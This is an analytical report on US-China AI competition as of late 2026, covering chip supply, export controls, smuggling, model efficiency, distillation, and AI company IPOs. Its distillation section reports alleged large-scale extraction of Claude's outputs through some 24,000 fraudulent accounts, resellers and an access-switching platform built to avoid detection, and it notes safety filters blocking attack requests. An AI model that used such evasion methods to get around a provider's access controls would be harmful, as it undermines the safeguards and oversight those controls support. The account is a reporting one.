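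Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei in 2026 shows how tight supply is. It expects the company to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips, half of them (750,000) with slower memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 430,000 would use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 240,000 Chinese HBM and 80,000 newly smuggled HBM. Together, the chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. At the top of Epoch AI's error range, the share is still only 6%.

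CXMT's expansion would close most of Huawei's memory gap with Nvidia by 2028, but Nvidia's better chips would cancel much of the benefit. If Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia would have about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and get 2.7 times as much computation from each gigabyte, making its output nearly 200 times as large. Epoch AI expects those ratios to be 11 and 9 in 2028, which would leave Nvidia's output about 100 times as large.

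Chan named fabrication as China's main near-term bottleneck, while Epoch AI names memory. Epoch AI's case is more detailed, and Huawei would probably not have designed a chip around slower memory if it had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But for the 750,000 chips that need no HBM, SMIC's fabrication capacity may well be the tighter limit.

Huawei competes best in assembling chips into clusters. Nvidia joins 72 chips in a rack so that all of them can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei's current system joins 384, and it planned to ship one with 8,192 by the end of 2026. In the larger system, data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. The system will work well only if software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei has not published the measurements that would show whether it does.

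China has a clear advantage in electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, and even Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper that argues for tighter export controls, listed "abundant and cheap energy" among Chinese developers' strengths. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly cut electricity prices by up to half for large data centres that use domestic chips, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*. Cheap power makes it affordable to run many inefficient chips in place of a few good ones, but it does not increase the supply of chips.

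China's reputation for fast construction is harder to confirm for AI data centres. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, the first building opened in June 2025, and the site reached 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. SpaceX's first Colossus site went from 100,000 to 200,000 in under six months, according to Epoch AI. A shortage of chips may explain Horinger's slow pace, however. Only about 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly in use, which suggests that China can construct data centres faster than it can fill them.

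### US export controls in December 2026

Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or related services to another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has run the controls on AI chips for China since October 2022. Their target is AI more than the chip trade itself, as CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argued. The policy has changed direction several times since the start of 2025:

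- **January 2025:** In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
- **April to July 2025:** The US stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier limits, and allowed them again three months later, as told by Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
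- **January 2026:** BIS began to consider licences for stronger chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse them.
- **May 2026:** BIS reminded exporters that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need a licence.
- **November 2026:** BIS extended the controls to data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

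#### Which chips Nvidia may sell

The H200 is the most powerful Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can realistically obtain. It is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remain off limits along with the newer Rubin. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the change in license policy. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, the buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The applicant must also list any remote users that are located in China or six other countries, or that have parent companies there.

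By January, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, nearly three times Nvidia's reported stock of 700,000, according to the Institute for Progress. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so filling those orders would have added more than two million H100-equivalents to China's total of perhaps 2.8 million.

Beijing has been less keen on Nvidia's chips than Chinese companies have. At the end of July 2025, two weeks after Washington let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track the chips or switch them off remotely, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia denied that its chips contain any such "backdoor". The Chinese government has also urged data centres to adopt domestic chips, and the provincial electricity discounts reward those that do. Beijing accepts slower AI development now in return for a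 larger market for Huawei and its Chinese competitors.

#### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute. Epoch AI collected allegations that chips had been diverted from legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false reports and undetected cases. It also estimated sales by brokers inside China. The two methods should give similar totals because every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, and their ranges largely overlap.

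Trade records suggest the same. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Individual shipments are harder to find. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth just $13.4 million, and concluded that they were almost certainly a small part of the total.

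In December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips. That would be 1.1 million chips if all were H100s, each needing about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling. This is above Epoch AI's middle estimate but within its range, and may include chips that arrived in 2026.

Chip smuggling became a political scandal in the autumn. C4ADS had already reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, had unclear ownership and that its owners might have ties to China. Megaspeed is also part of the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) covers the renewed debate over whether Washington does enough to keep chips from China. Huang lost his post, regained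 it, and testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

#### Renting chips abroad

Until November the controls mainly covered the sale of chips, so a Chinese developer could rent time on restricted chips in another country. Anthropic's paper cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House said in July that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

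The new rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so about 750 H100s reach the threshold. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's computing between connected sites.

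The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. The rule has therefore had little time to slow any Chinese model, but it has already hurt suppliers. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), and reported that Nvidia had told partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

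BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so it is unclear whether developers who rented before November broke the law.

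### From a compute shortage to a delay in months

A shortage of compute can be converted into a delay. Suppose the leader's largest training run grows g-fold every year, and the follower has R times less compute. The leader was at the follower's present level T years ago, where g^T = R. Taking logarithms gives

T = ln R / ln g

The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Stanford HAI found the same growth rate for the world's total capacity. Data-centre growth is only a proxy for the growth of training runs, so the table also shows the result for fivefold growth a year.

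| Measure of the shortage | R | Delay if g = 3.3 | Delay if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs of 2025 with public figures | 33 | 35 months | 26 months |
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | 26 | 33 months | 24 months |
| Colossus 2 against Horinger | 14 | 27 months | 20 months |
| Compute added in each country since 2022 | 7.2 | 20 months | 15 months |

The formula works reasonably well for hardware. The world's largest AI data centre reached 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and Horinger reached 81,000 in August 2026, a delay of 24 months compared with the calculated 27. An error in R has a limited effect on the result. If the true shortage were half as large, the delay would be seven months shorter.

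The formula fails badly for models. Epoch AI puts the average lag for Chinese models at seven months. At the same growth rate, that corresponds to only a twofold shortage of compute, far smaller than any in the table.

The biggest omission is progress in methods, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability each year. If the leader's compute grows g-fold a year, methods improve h-fold a year and both countries get them at the same time, the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g × h a year. The delay for a compute gap of R is then ln R / (ln g + ln h) years. With an illustrative h of 3, the 7.2-fold national compute gap gives a delay of 10 months instead of 20, and the 33-fold gap in training runs gives 18 months. The assumption that both countries share methods is partly true, because methods spread through published research and open models.

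The national totals also exaggerate the difference between the competing companies. Epoch AI found that leading American developers use only part of their country's compute. Serving their many customers takes up much of that part. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, so they probably have fewer heavy users to serve and can use a larger share of their chips for training.

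The 33-fold figure, which compares xAI's Grok 4 with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, also has problems. Grok 4 gained less from its size than might be expected, since Stanford HAI noted that an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters achieved comparable results on several benchmarks. Chinese training runs in 2026, some on rented American chips, may also be much larger than Qwen3-Max's. Distillation and Chinese developers' own efficiency improvements account for some of the remaining difference.

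If computing power grew more slowly, the same shortage would mean a longer delay. If it only doubled each year, a 7.2-fold shortage would mean a delay of nearly three years, without accounting for better methods. Epoch AI thinks growth at the top developers could slow within a few years, once they use most of the chips the world produces.

### Do the controls preserve the lead?

One argument for export controls is that China would gain a lot of computing power without them. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. On ChinaTalk's figures, those exports would roughly double the computing power available to Chinese companies. They would also leave less for other customers, since the Institute for Progress estimated that for each exported H200, Nvidia could instead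 have made enough newer B200 chips to provide 1.7 times as much processing performance.

Anthropic argues that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It has a commercial interest in the argument because it competes with the companies that would lose chips, but the arithmetic is reasonable. Anthropic cited a study that put the American advantage under tighter controls at about 11 times, which gives a lead of 24 months under the simple formula and about 13 under the version with shared methods. It is unclear whether distillation can be stopped. The paper also reported that executives at leading Chinese developers name a lack of compute as a chief constraint, which is better evidence than Anthropic's own opinion.

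The argument against export controls is that they create the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023. By 2025 Chinese chips had 41%, and Huawei made about half of those. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026. Chan told Congress that controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term. SMIC is testing a Chinese-made lithography machine of the older type, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the newer EUV type. Developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips also find faults in its software, which helps Huawei fix them.

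The rise to 41% is weaker evidence than it looks. Chinese chipmakers can gain market share because their chips improve or because Nvidia can't sell its best ones, and the sales restrictions on Nvidia clearly contributed here. Anthropic adds that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began. Chan agrees that the effort goes back decades, but he says American restrictions, beginning with those on Huawei under the first Trump administration, greatly accelerated it.

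The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that H200 sales help Chinese developers train frontier models in the short term but do not change China's drive to replace American technology. China has been cut off once, so it has good reason to keep building its own supply whatever the US allows this year. This undermines the main argument for selling H200s, which is that sales would keep China dependent on Nvidia.

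Both sides can be right, because the benefits of the controls come sooner than the drawbacks. The controls limit Chinese compute now, while Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines to matter until after 2030. Even on optimistic assumptions about memory, it estimates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12–18% of Nvidia's in 2028. Controls look most worthwhile to people who, like Anthropic, expect AI to transform the balance of power by about 2028. People who expect the contest to last for decades have more reason to worry about a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers.

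## How Chinese developers stay close with less

Chinese developers make up for their shortage of computing power mainly by designing models that need less of it, training on the outputs of American models (distillation), and publishing methods that other developers can reuse. Distillation probably narrows the gap most, because American developers can adopt published efficiency methods too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimated that distillation could cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

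### Models that need less compute

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them, less than 4%, for each token. Nearly every layer contains 896 small networks, called experts, and a router picks the 16 best suited to each token. Two more experts process every token. A sparse model like this can store a lot of knowledge and still be fairly cheap to train and run, because the amount of arithmetic depends on how many parameters are used for each token.

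DeepSeek V4 Pro works in the same way, with 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters active. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says that the company trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ operations

That is about a fiftieth of what xAI used for Grok 4, although the rule leaves out attention and the later stages of training. If all 1.6 trillion parameters had been active, the same run would have needed 33 times as much compute.

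Attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text, takes a lot of memory and computation when the text is long. For each new token, the model compares a list of numbers called a query, q, with a key, kᵢ, for every earlier token. It then adds up the earlier tokens' values, vᵢ, giving more weight to those whose keys better match the query. It has to keep every key and value in memory, and the computation per token grows with the length of the text.

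Most of K3's layers use a cheaper version, which codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, explains step by step. If the weight is simply the product of query and key, the sum can be rearranged:

Σ (q·kᵢ) vᵢ = qᵀ (Σ kᵢvᵢᵀ) = qᵀS

S is a fixed table of 128 × 128 numbers. The model adds each new token to S and can then discard the token's key and value, so the millionth token takes no more work than the tenth. Memories blur together in so small a table, so K3 fades old entries and erases what a new key would already retrieve before it writes the new value. It also keeps ordinary attention in 24 of its 93 layers to recover exact details, which limits the memory saving to a factor of about 3.9.

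DeepSeek V4 compresses the attention keys and values, and some of its layers use only the most relevant ones. On a million-token text, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much attention memory as DeepSeek V3.2.

Both developers also save memory by storing numbers less precisely. K3's weights are four bits each, so 2.8 trillion of them fill about 1.4 terabytes, compared with 5.6 terabytes at the more usual 16 bits. Rounding this coarse would normally damage a model, so Moonshot applied it during the later stages of training so the model could adapt. The memory saving is especially useful to companies short of high-bandwidth memory.

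Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that changes in design, data and training together made the model about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which was a year older. If methods across the industry improve about threefold a year, that gain would at most keep pace. American developers probably use similar techniques, but they publish too little for anyone to check.

Epoch AI doubts that companies with less compute innovate faster. Scarcity does push them to take risks on efficient designs, but most research compute goes to experiments, and richer companies can run more of those. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

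### How distillation works

To distil a rival's model, a developer writes many prompts in an area it wants to improve, such as coding, and sends them to the stronger model (the teacher). It filters the answers and trains its own model (the student) to reproduce them. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student to reduce

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

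where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The sum reaches zero only if the student would have predicted every token with certainty. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, or write practice tasks that the student then learns from by trial and error.

Developers routinely distil their own models. DeepSeek trained separate V4 specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one model. Because it owned the specialists, it could use the probabilities they assigned to every possible next token. Someone distilling Claude from outside has to work mainly from finished text, and so learns less from each answer.

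Distillation does not take much data. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. The models DeepSeek distilled from R1 came closer to it in mathematics than in science. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97%, but 62% on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 72%. Another with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science.

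By a rough calculation, China's sevenfold shortage of compute implies a delay of about ten months if both countries use the same methods. If distillation cut the compute needed by an illustrative factor of three, the delay would fall to between four and five months, well within the range of public estimates.

Nathan Lambert gave distillation less credit in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026). He called it "not a panacea" and predicted that restricting it would not determine the balance of capabilities.

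### The accusations and the replies

American complaints go back to at least 2024. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. In February 2026, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to replicate American models, according to Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026).

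Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave more detail that month. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. Anthropic said it had traced the traffic through internet addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

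Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns in an April memo. In July, he alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot allegedly built a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between means of access to avoid detection (quoted in Nextgov, *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft*, 2026).

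On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA called distillation the "critical core" of model development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Anthropic also released new figures in September, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collected them. The figures cover periods of different lengths, so the last column converts them to daily averages.

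| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

China's Commerce Ministry replied in July that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, points out that the ministry denied the practice but also argued that it was widespread in both countries. In September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted, Chen and Li (2026) reported in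 *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times. Washington does not object to the technique itself. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quoted Kratsios as saying that "legitimate" distillation plays a vital role in open innovation.

The ministry also argued that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly to be copies. This argument is only partly convincing for Kimi K3. Users had Fable 5 by 11 June, judging by an Anthropic apology about its safeguards that Willison (2026) quoted, and Moonshot released K3 five weeks later. Five weeks is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but probably long enough to fine-tune one on Fable's answers.

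Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February accusations to argue for tighter chip controls. But the accusations could also hurt Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, because investors might pay less for a company whose models are easy to copy. Osmonbekov (2026) raised this problem in June in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*.

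Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's account records, and the US agencies may have relied partly on the same data. Still, several American companies have reported similar activity, so large-scale extraction very probably happened. It is much less certain how much this improved the Chinese models. Lambert notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most distillation is fairly benign and uses a model to process and refine existing data.

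### Do weak hacking scores point to distillation?

Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on general tests but earned less than half as much credit for building cyberattacks. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a developer copying Claude would collect many answers about programming but very few about attacks.

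Distilled models seem to struggle with long, difficult tasks whether or not they involve hacking. GLM-5.2, from another accused company, also fell far behind on PortBench, whose programming tasks are harmless and give a safety filter no reason to block them. If filters were the main reason for the gap, distilled models should be weak only where filters block answers.

Lambert's explanation is that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American ones do. Another explanation is that long tasks require large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and learns from its own successes and failures. For that, a developer needs its own compute and practice environments, however many of Claude's answers it has collected. American developers may also have trained their models more heavily on computer security. Any of these would produce much the same scores,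 so the hacking results add little to the evidence from account records.

Chinese developers also show signs of independent skill. K3 topped a coding leaderboard run by the testing company Arena, ahead of Fable 5. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenged the perception that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. The ranking doesn't rule out distillation, because a model trained on another model's outputs can surpass it with further training.

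### Building on each other's work

Kimi K3 is based heavily on DeepSeek's published research. Its 24 ordinary attention layers use a compression method from DeepSeek-V2 that shrinks their memory about 42-fold. Its division of experts into those that are always active and those chosen by a router also comes from DeepSeek.

Moonshot improved on DeepSeek's method for keeping experts equally busy. After each training step, DeepSeek's method makes overloaded experts slightly less likely to be picked, by a fixed amount. With 896 experts, a fixed correction either overshoots or works too slowly, so Moonshot calculates the size of each correction from the router's scores. Moonshot published the code for several of K3's components, so other developers can now improve on them.

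Sharing saves compute because developers need to run fewer experiments, on which MiniMax and Z.ai spend far more than on their final training runs. However, developers everywhere can make the same savings, including American companies. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) tested K3's attention method against the one in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, found that K3's raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points, and adopted it. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* adds that Western developers may lawfully train on the outputs of Chinese open models but not on those of GPT or Claude. Some abilities of American models may therefore reach American start-ups through Chinese models.

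### Prices and users

Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3. Mozilla calculated in August that this was 30% of Fable 5's price, for a score two points lower on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Input costs $0.30 per million tokens when Moonshot's servers have recently processed the same text. Moonshot says this applies to more than 90% of input in coding work, which would bring the average input price to at most $0.57 per million tokens (0.9 × $0.30 + 0.1 × $3).

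Open weights push prices down because any company with enough chips can offer the same model without paying to develop it. The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. But on 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first list-price rise that Mozilla recorded for an open model. Lambert expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding difficulties as early as late 2026.

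Chinese models are popular among developers who choose freely between suppliers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, seven of the ten most-used models in August were Chinese and open-weight. DeepSeek also overtook Google in requests that month. These figures overstate China's share of the whole market, because most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter.

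Larger hosting companies are also seeing strong demand. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. In a survey by Mozilla and the research company SlashData, 79% of developers used open models from any country, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production, mainly because they were harder to deploy and maintain.

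### If the leaders hold back their best models

Distillation should slow if American developers stop selling their best models, because distillers need access to a model to collect its answers. Restricting what customers see could have a similar effect. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data. A 90% cut to the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected would leave 10 billion, more than the 4 billion that Epoch AI considers enough to distil R1. A 99% cut would leave only 1 billion.

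Followers would also find it harder to copy ideas, though not impossible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, several other developers built their own within months despite having few technical details. Knowing that a method works is sometimes enough to reproduce it. A leader that withholds a model but announces its results still reveals that the method works, unlike one that announces nothing.

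Independent research and work shared among Chinese developers should continue at the same pace. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 offers some evidence, since it nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench even though Anthropic had restricted access to that model. Z.ai may have learned from other American models, but those models' filters were supposed to block work on exploits.

The gap could still grow if the leading developers used their unreleased models to speed up their research. Epoch AI considers this effect modest so far but expects it to become more important within a few years.

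Chinese models trained after Anthropic's new safeguards took effect will be a better test, but the US restrictions on renting chips abroad came at almost the same time. If the lag grows in 2027, either could be responsible. A chip shortage should slow progress in all areas, while a loss of distillation should mainly slow progress in coding and agent work, the abilities that Anthropic says the Chinese companies were trying to copy.

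## Which AI developers have gone public, and what the money buys

Four developers of general-purpose AI models sold shares to the public for the first time in 2026. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January and raised about $1.2 billion between them. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November. If both American companies spent all that money on data centres, China's lag would grow by perhaps one or two months. Being listed probably matters more than the money raised so far, because a listed company can go back to investors for larger sums later.

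Google, Meta and Alibaba have been public for years and pay for much of their AI work with profits from advertising, shopping and cloud services. The newly listed model developers have no such profits.

### How a listing works

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public on a stock exchange for the first time. It never has to repay the money, but the buyers own part of the company and of any future profits. Anthropic's IPO took less than six months from the first filing to the first trade.

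On 1 June, Anthropic confidentially sent a draft of its registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. A confidential draft lets the regulator ask for changes before competitors see the figures. Filing one doesn't commit the company to selling shares.

Anthropic published its prospectus, the legal document that sets out a company's finances, ownership and risks, on 26 October. US rules require at least 15 days between publication and the roadshow, in which managers present the offer to large investors. Anthropic's roadshow began 15 days later, on 10 November. The company first proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.

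The banks running the sale, called underwriters, then collected orders. Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to raise the price to $83 a share and the number of shares to 980 million, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

Underwriters usually sell about 15% more shares than the company has issued. If the price rises, they buy the extra shares from the company at the IPO price. If it falls, they buy them on the market instead, which supports the price. Anthropic's shares rose, and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the banks had bought all 147 million extra shares. This brought the total raised to $93.5 billion, up from the $81.3 billion in most headlines.

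A company receives money only for the new shares it creates. In its pricing announcement, Anthropic (2026) said existing shareholders were selling 23.6 million of the 980 million shares, so about $2 billion went to them.

Staff and early investors normally agree not to sell their shares during a lock-up period, often about 180 days. When it ends, many more shares can reach the market at once and push the price down. A lower price doesn't reduce the cash the company already has, but it means the company would raise less per share in its next sale.

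After listing, a company can create and sell more shares whenever investors want to buy them. A company worth $1.5 trillion can raise about $15 billion by issuing 1% more shares. Listed companies can also use shares to pay staff or buy other companies, and they can borrow more easily because lenders can see their market value.

### SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI

SpaceX filed confidentially for an IPO in April and published its prospectus on 20 May, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Its $75 billion offering in June valued the company at nearly $1.75 trillion. Its value rose to $2.1 trillion on the first day of trading and had fallen to about $1.95 trillion by 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). SpaceX also builds rockets and runs a satellite internet service, so its AI division has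 to share the money.

Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares privately, alongside its IPO. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, listed the buyers as Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC. Several supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through others, so part of their investment will come back to them as revenue. Such circular deals make demand look more independent than it is. If Anthropic does badly, these suppliers could also lose money both as shareholders and as sellers.

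Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the IPO price. Selling the original 980 million shares at the closing price would have raised nearly $14 billion more.

OpenAI has started the same process but has not finished it. It filed confidentially on 8 June, a week after Anthropic, and said then that it might stay private for longer, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or sooner if its business kept growing fast. She called the IPO "another fundraise", as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*.

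OpenAI can wait to go public because it raised $122 billion from private investors in March, more than Anthropic raised in its IPO. Anthropic also raised $65 billion privately in May, before its IPO. An American developer can therefore raise very large sums without listing, at least while private investors remain enthusiastic.

### Is Anthropic worth $1 trillion or $1.5 trillion?

Reports of Anthropic's value before and at its IPO ranged from about $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, mainly because journalists counted different numbers of shares. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* reports that the company expected to have about 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the IPO and the private sale. The higher valuations also include stock options, shares promised to staff and other securities that could become shares later. Dividing those valuations by the share price gives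 a "fully diluted" total of about 18 billion shares.

| Price per share | When | 13.09 billion shares | 18 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | Bottom of the first price range | $0.92 trillion | $1.26 trillion |
| $78 | Top of the first price range | $1.02 trillion | $1.40 trillion |
| $83 | IPO price | $1.09 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| $111.50 | First trade | $1.46 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
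| $97.17 | End of the first day | $1.27 trillion | $1.75 trillion |

The smaller count predates the enlarged offering and the underwriters' extra shares, which would add about 2%. The larger count better reflects a buyer's long-run stake, because nearly five billion more shares could dilute existing ones. It is also the usual basis for private valuations, so Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May is best compared with the $1.5 trillion at the IPO.

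The public bought only 1.127 billion shares, about 6% of the fully diluted total, so a fairly small group of buyers set the price used to value the whole company. That price could change considerably once the other holders are free to sell.

### Anthropic's revenue and its $104 billion loss

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier. Its net loss over the same period was $104 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026), but almost none of that loss came from running the business.

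| Billions of dollars | January to June | July to September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Other losses, mainly revaluations | 80.1 | 22.7 | 102.8 |
| Net loss | 80.7 | 23.3 | 104.0 |

The revaluations mostly concern convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. If an investor lends $1 billion and the shares it is due to receive rise in value to $3 billion, the company must record the extra $2 billion as an expense, even though it has paid nobody. The recorded value of Anthropic's notes rose sharply because the company became more valuable. In the third quarter, changes in the value of these notes and similar contracts accounted for $21.9 billion of its $23.3 billion net loss, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

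The same effect distorted the previous year's accounts. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that $34 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion loss in 2025 was an accounting charge.

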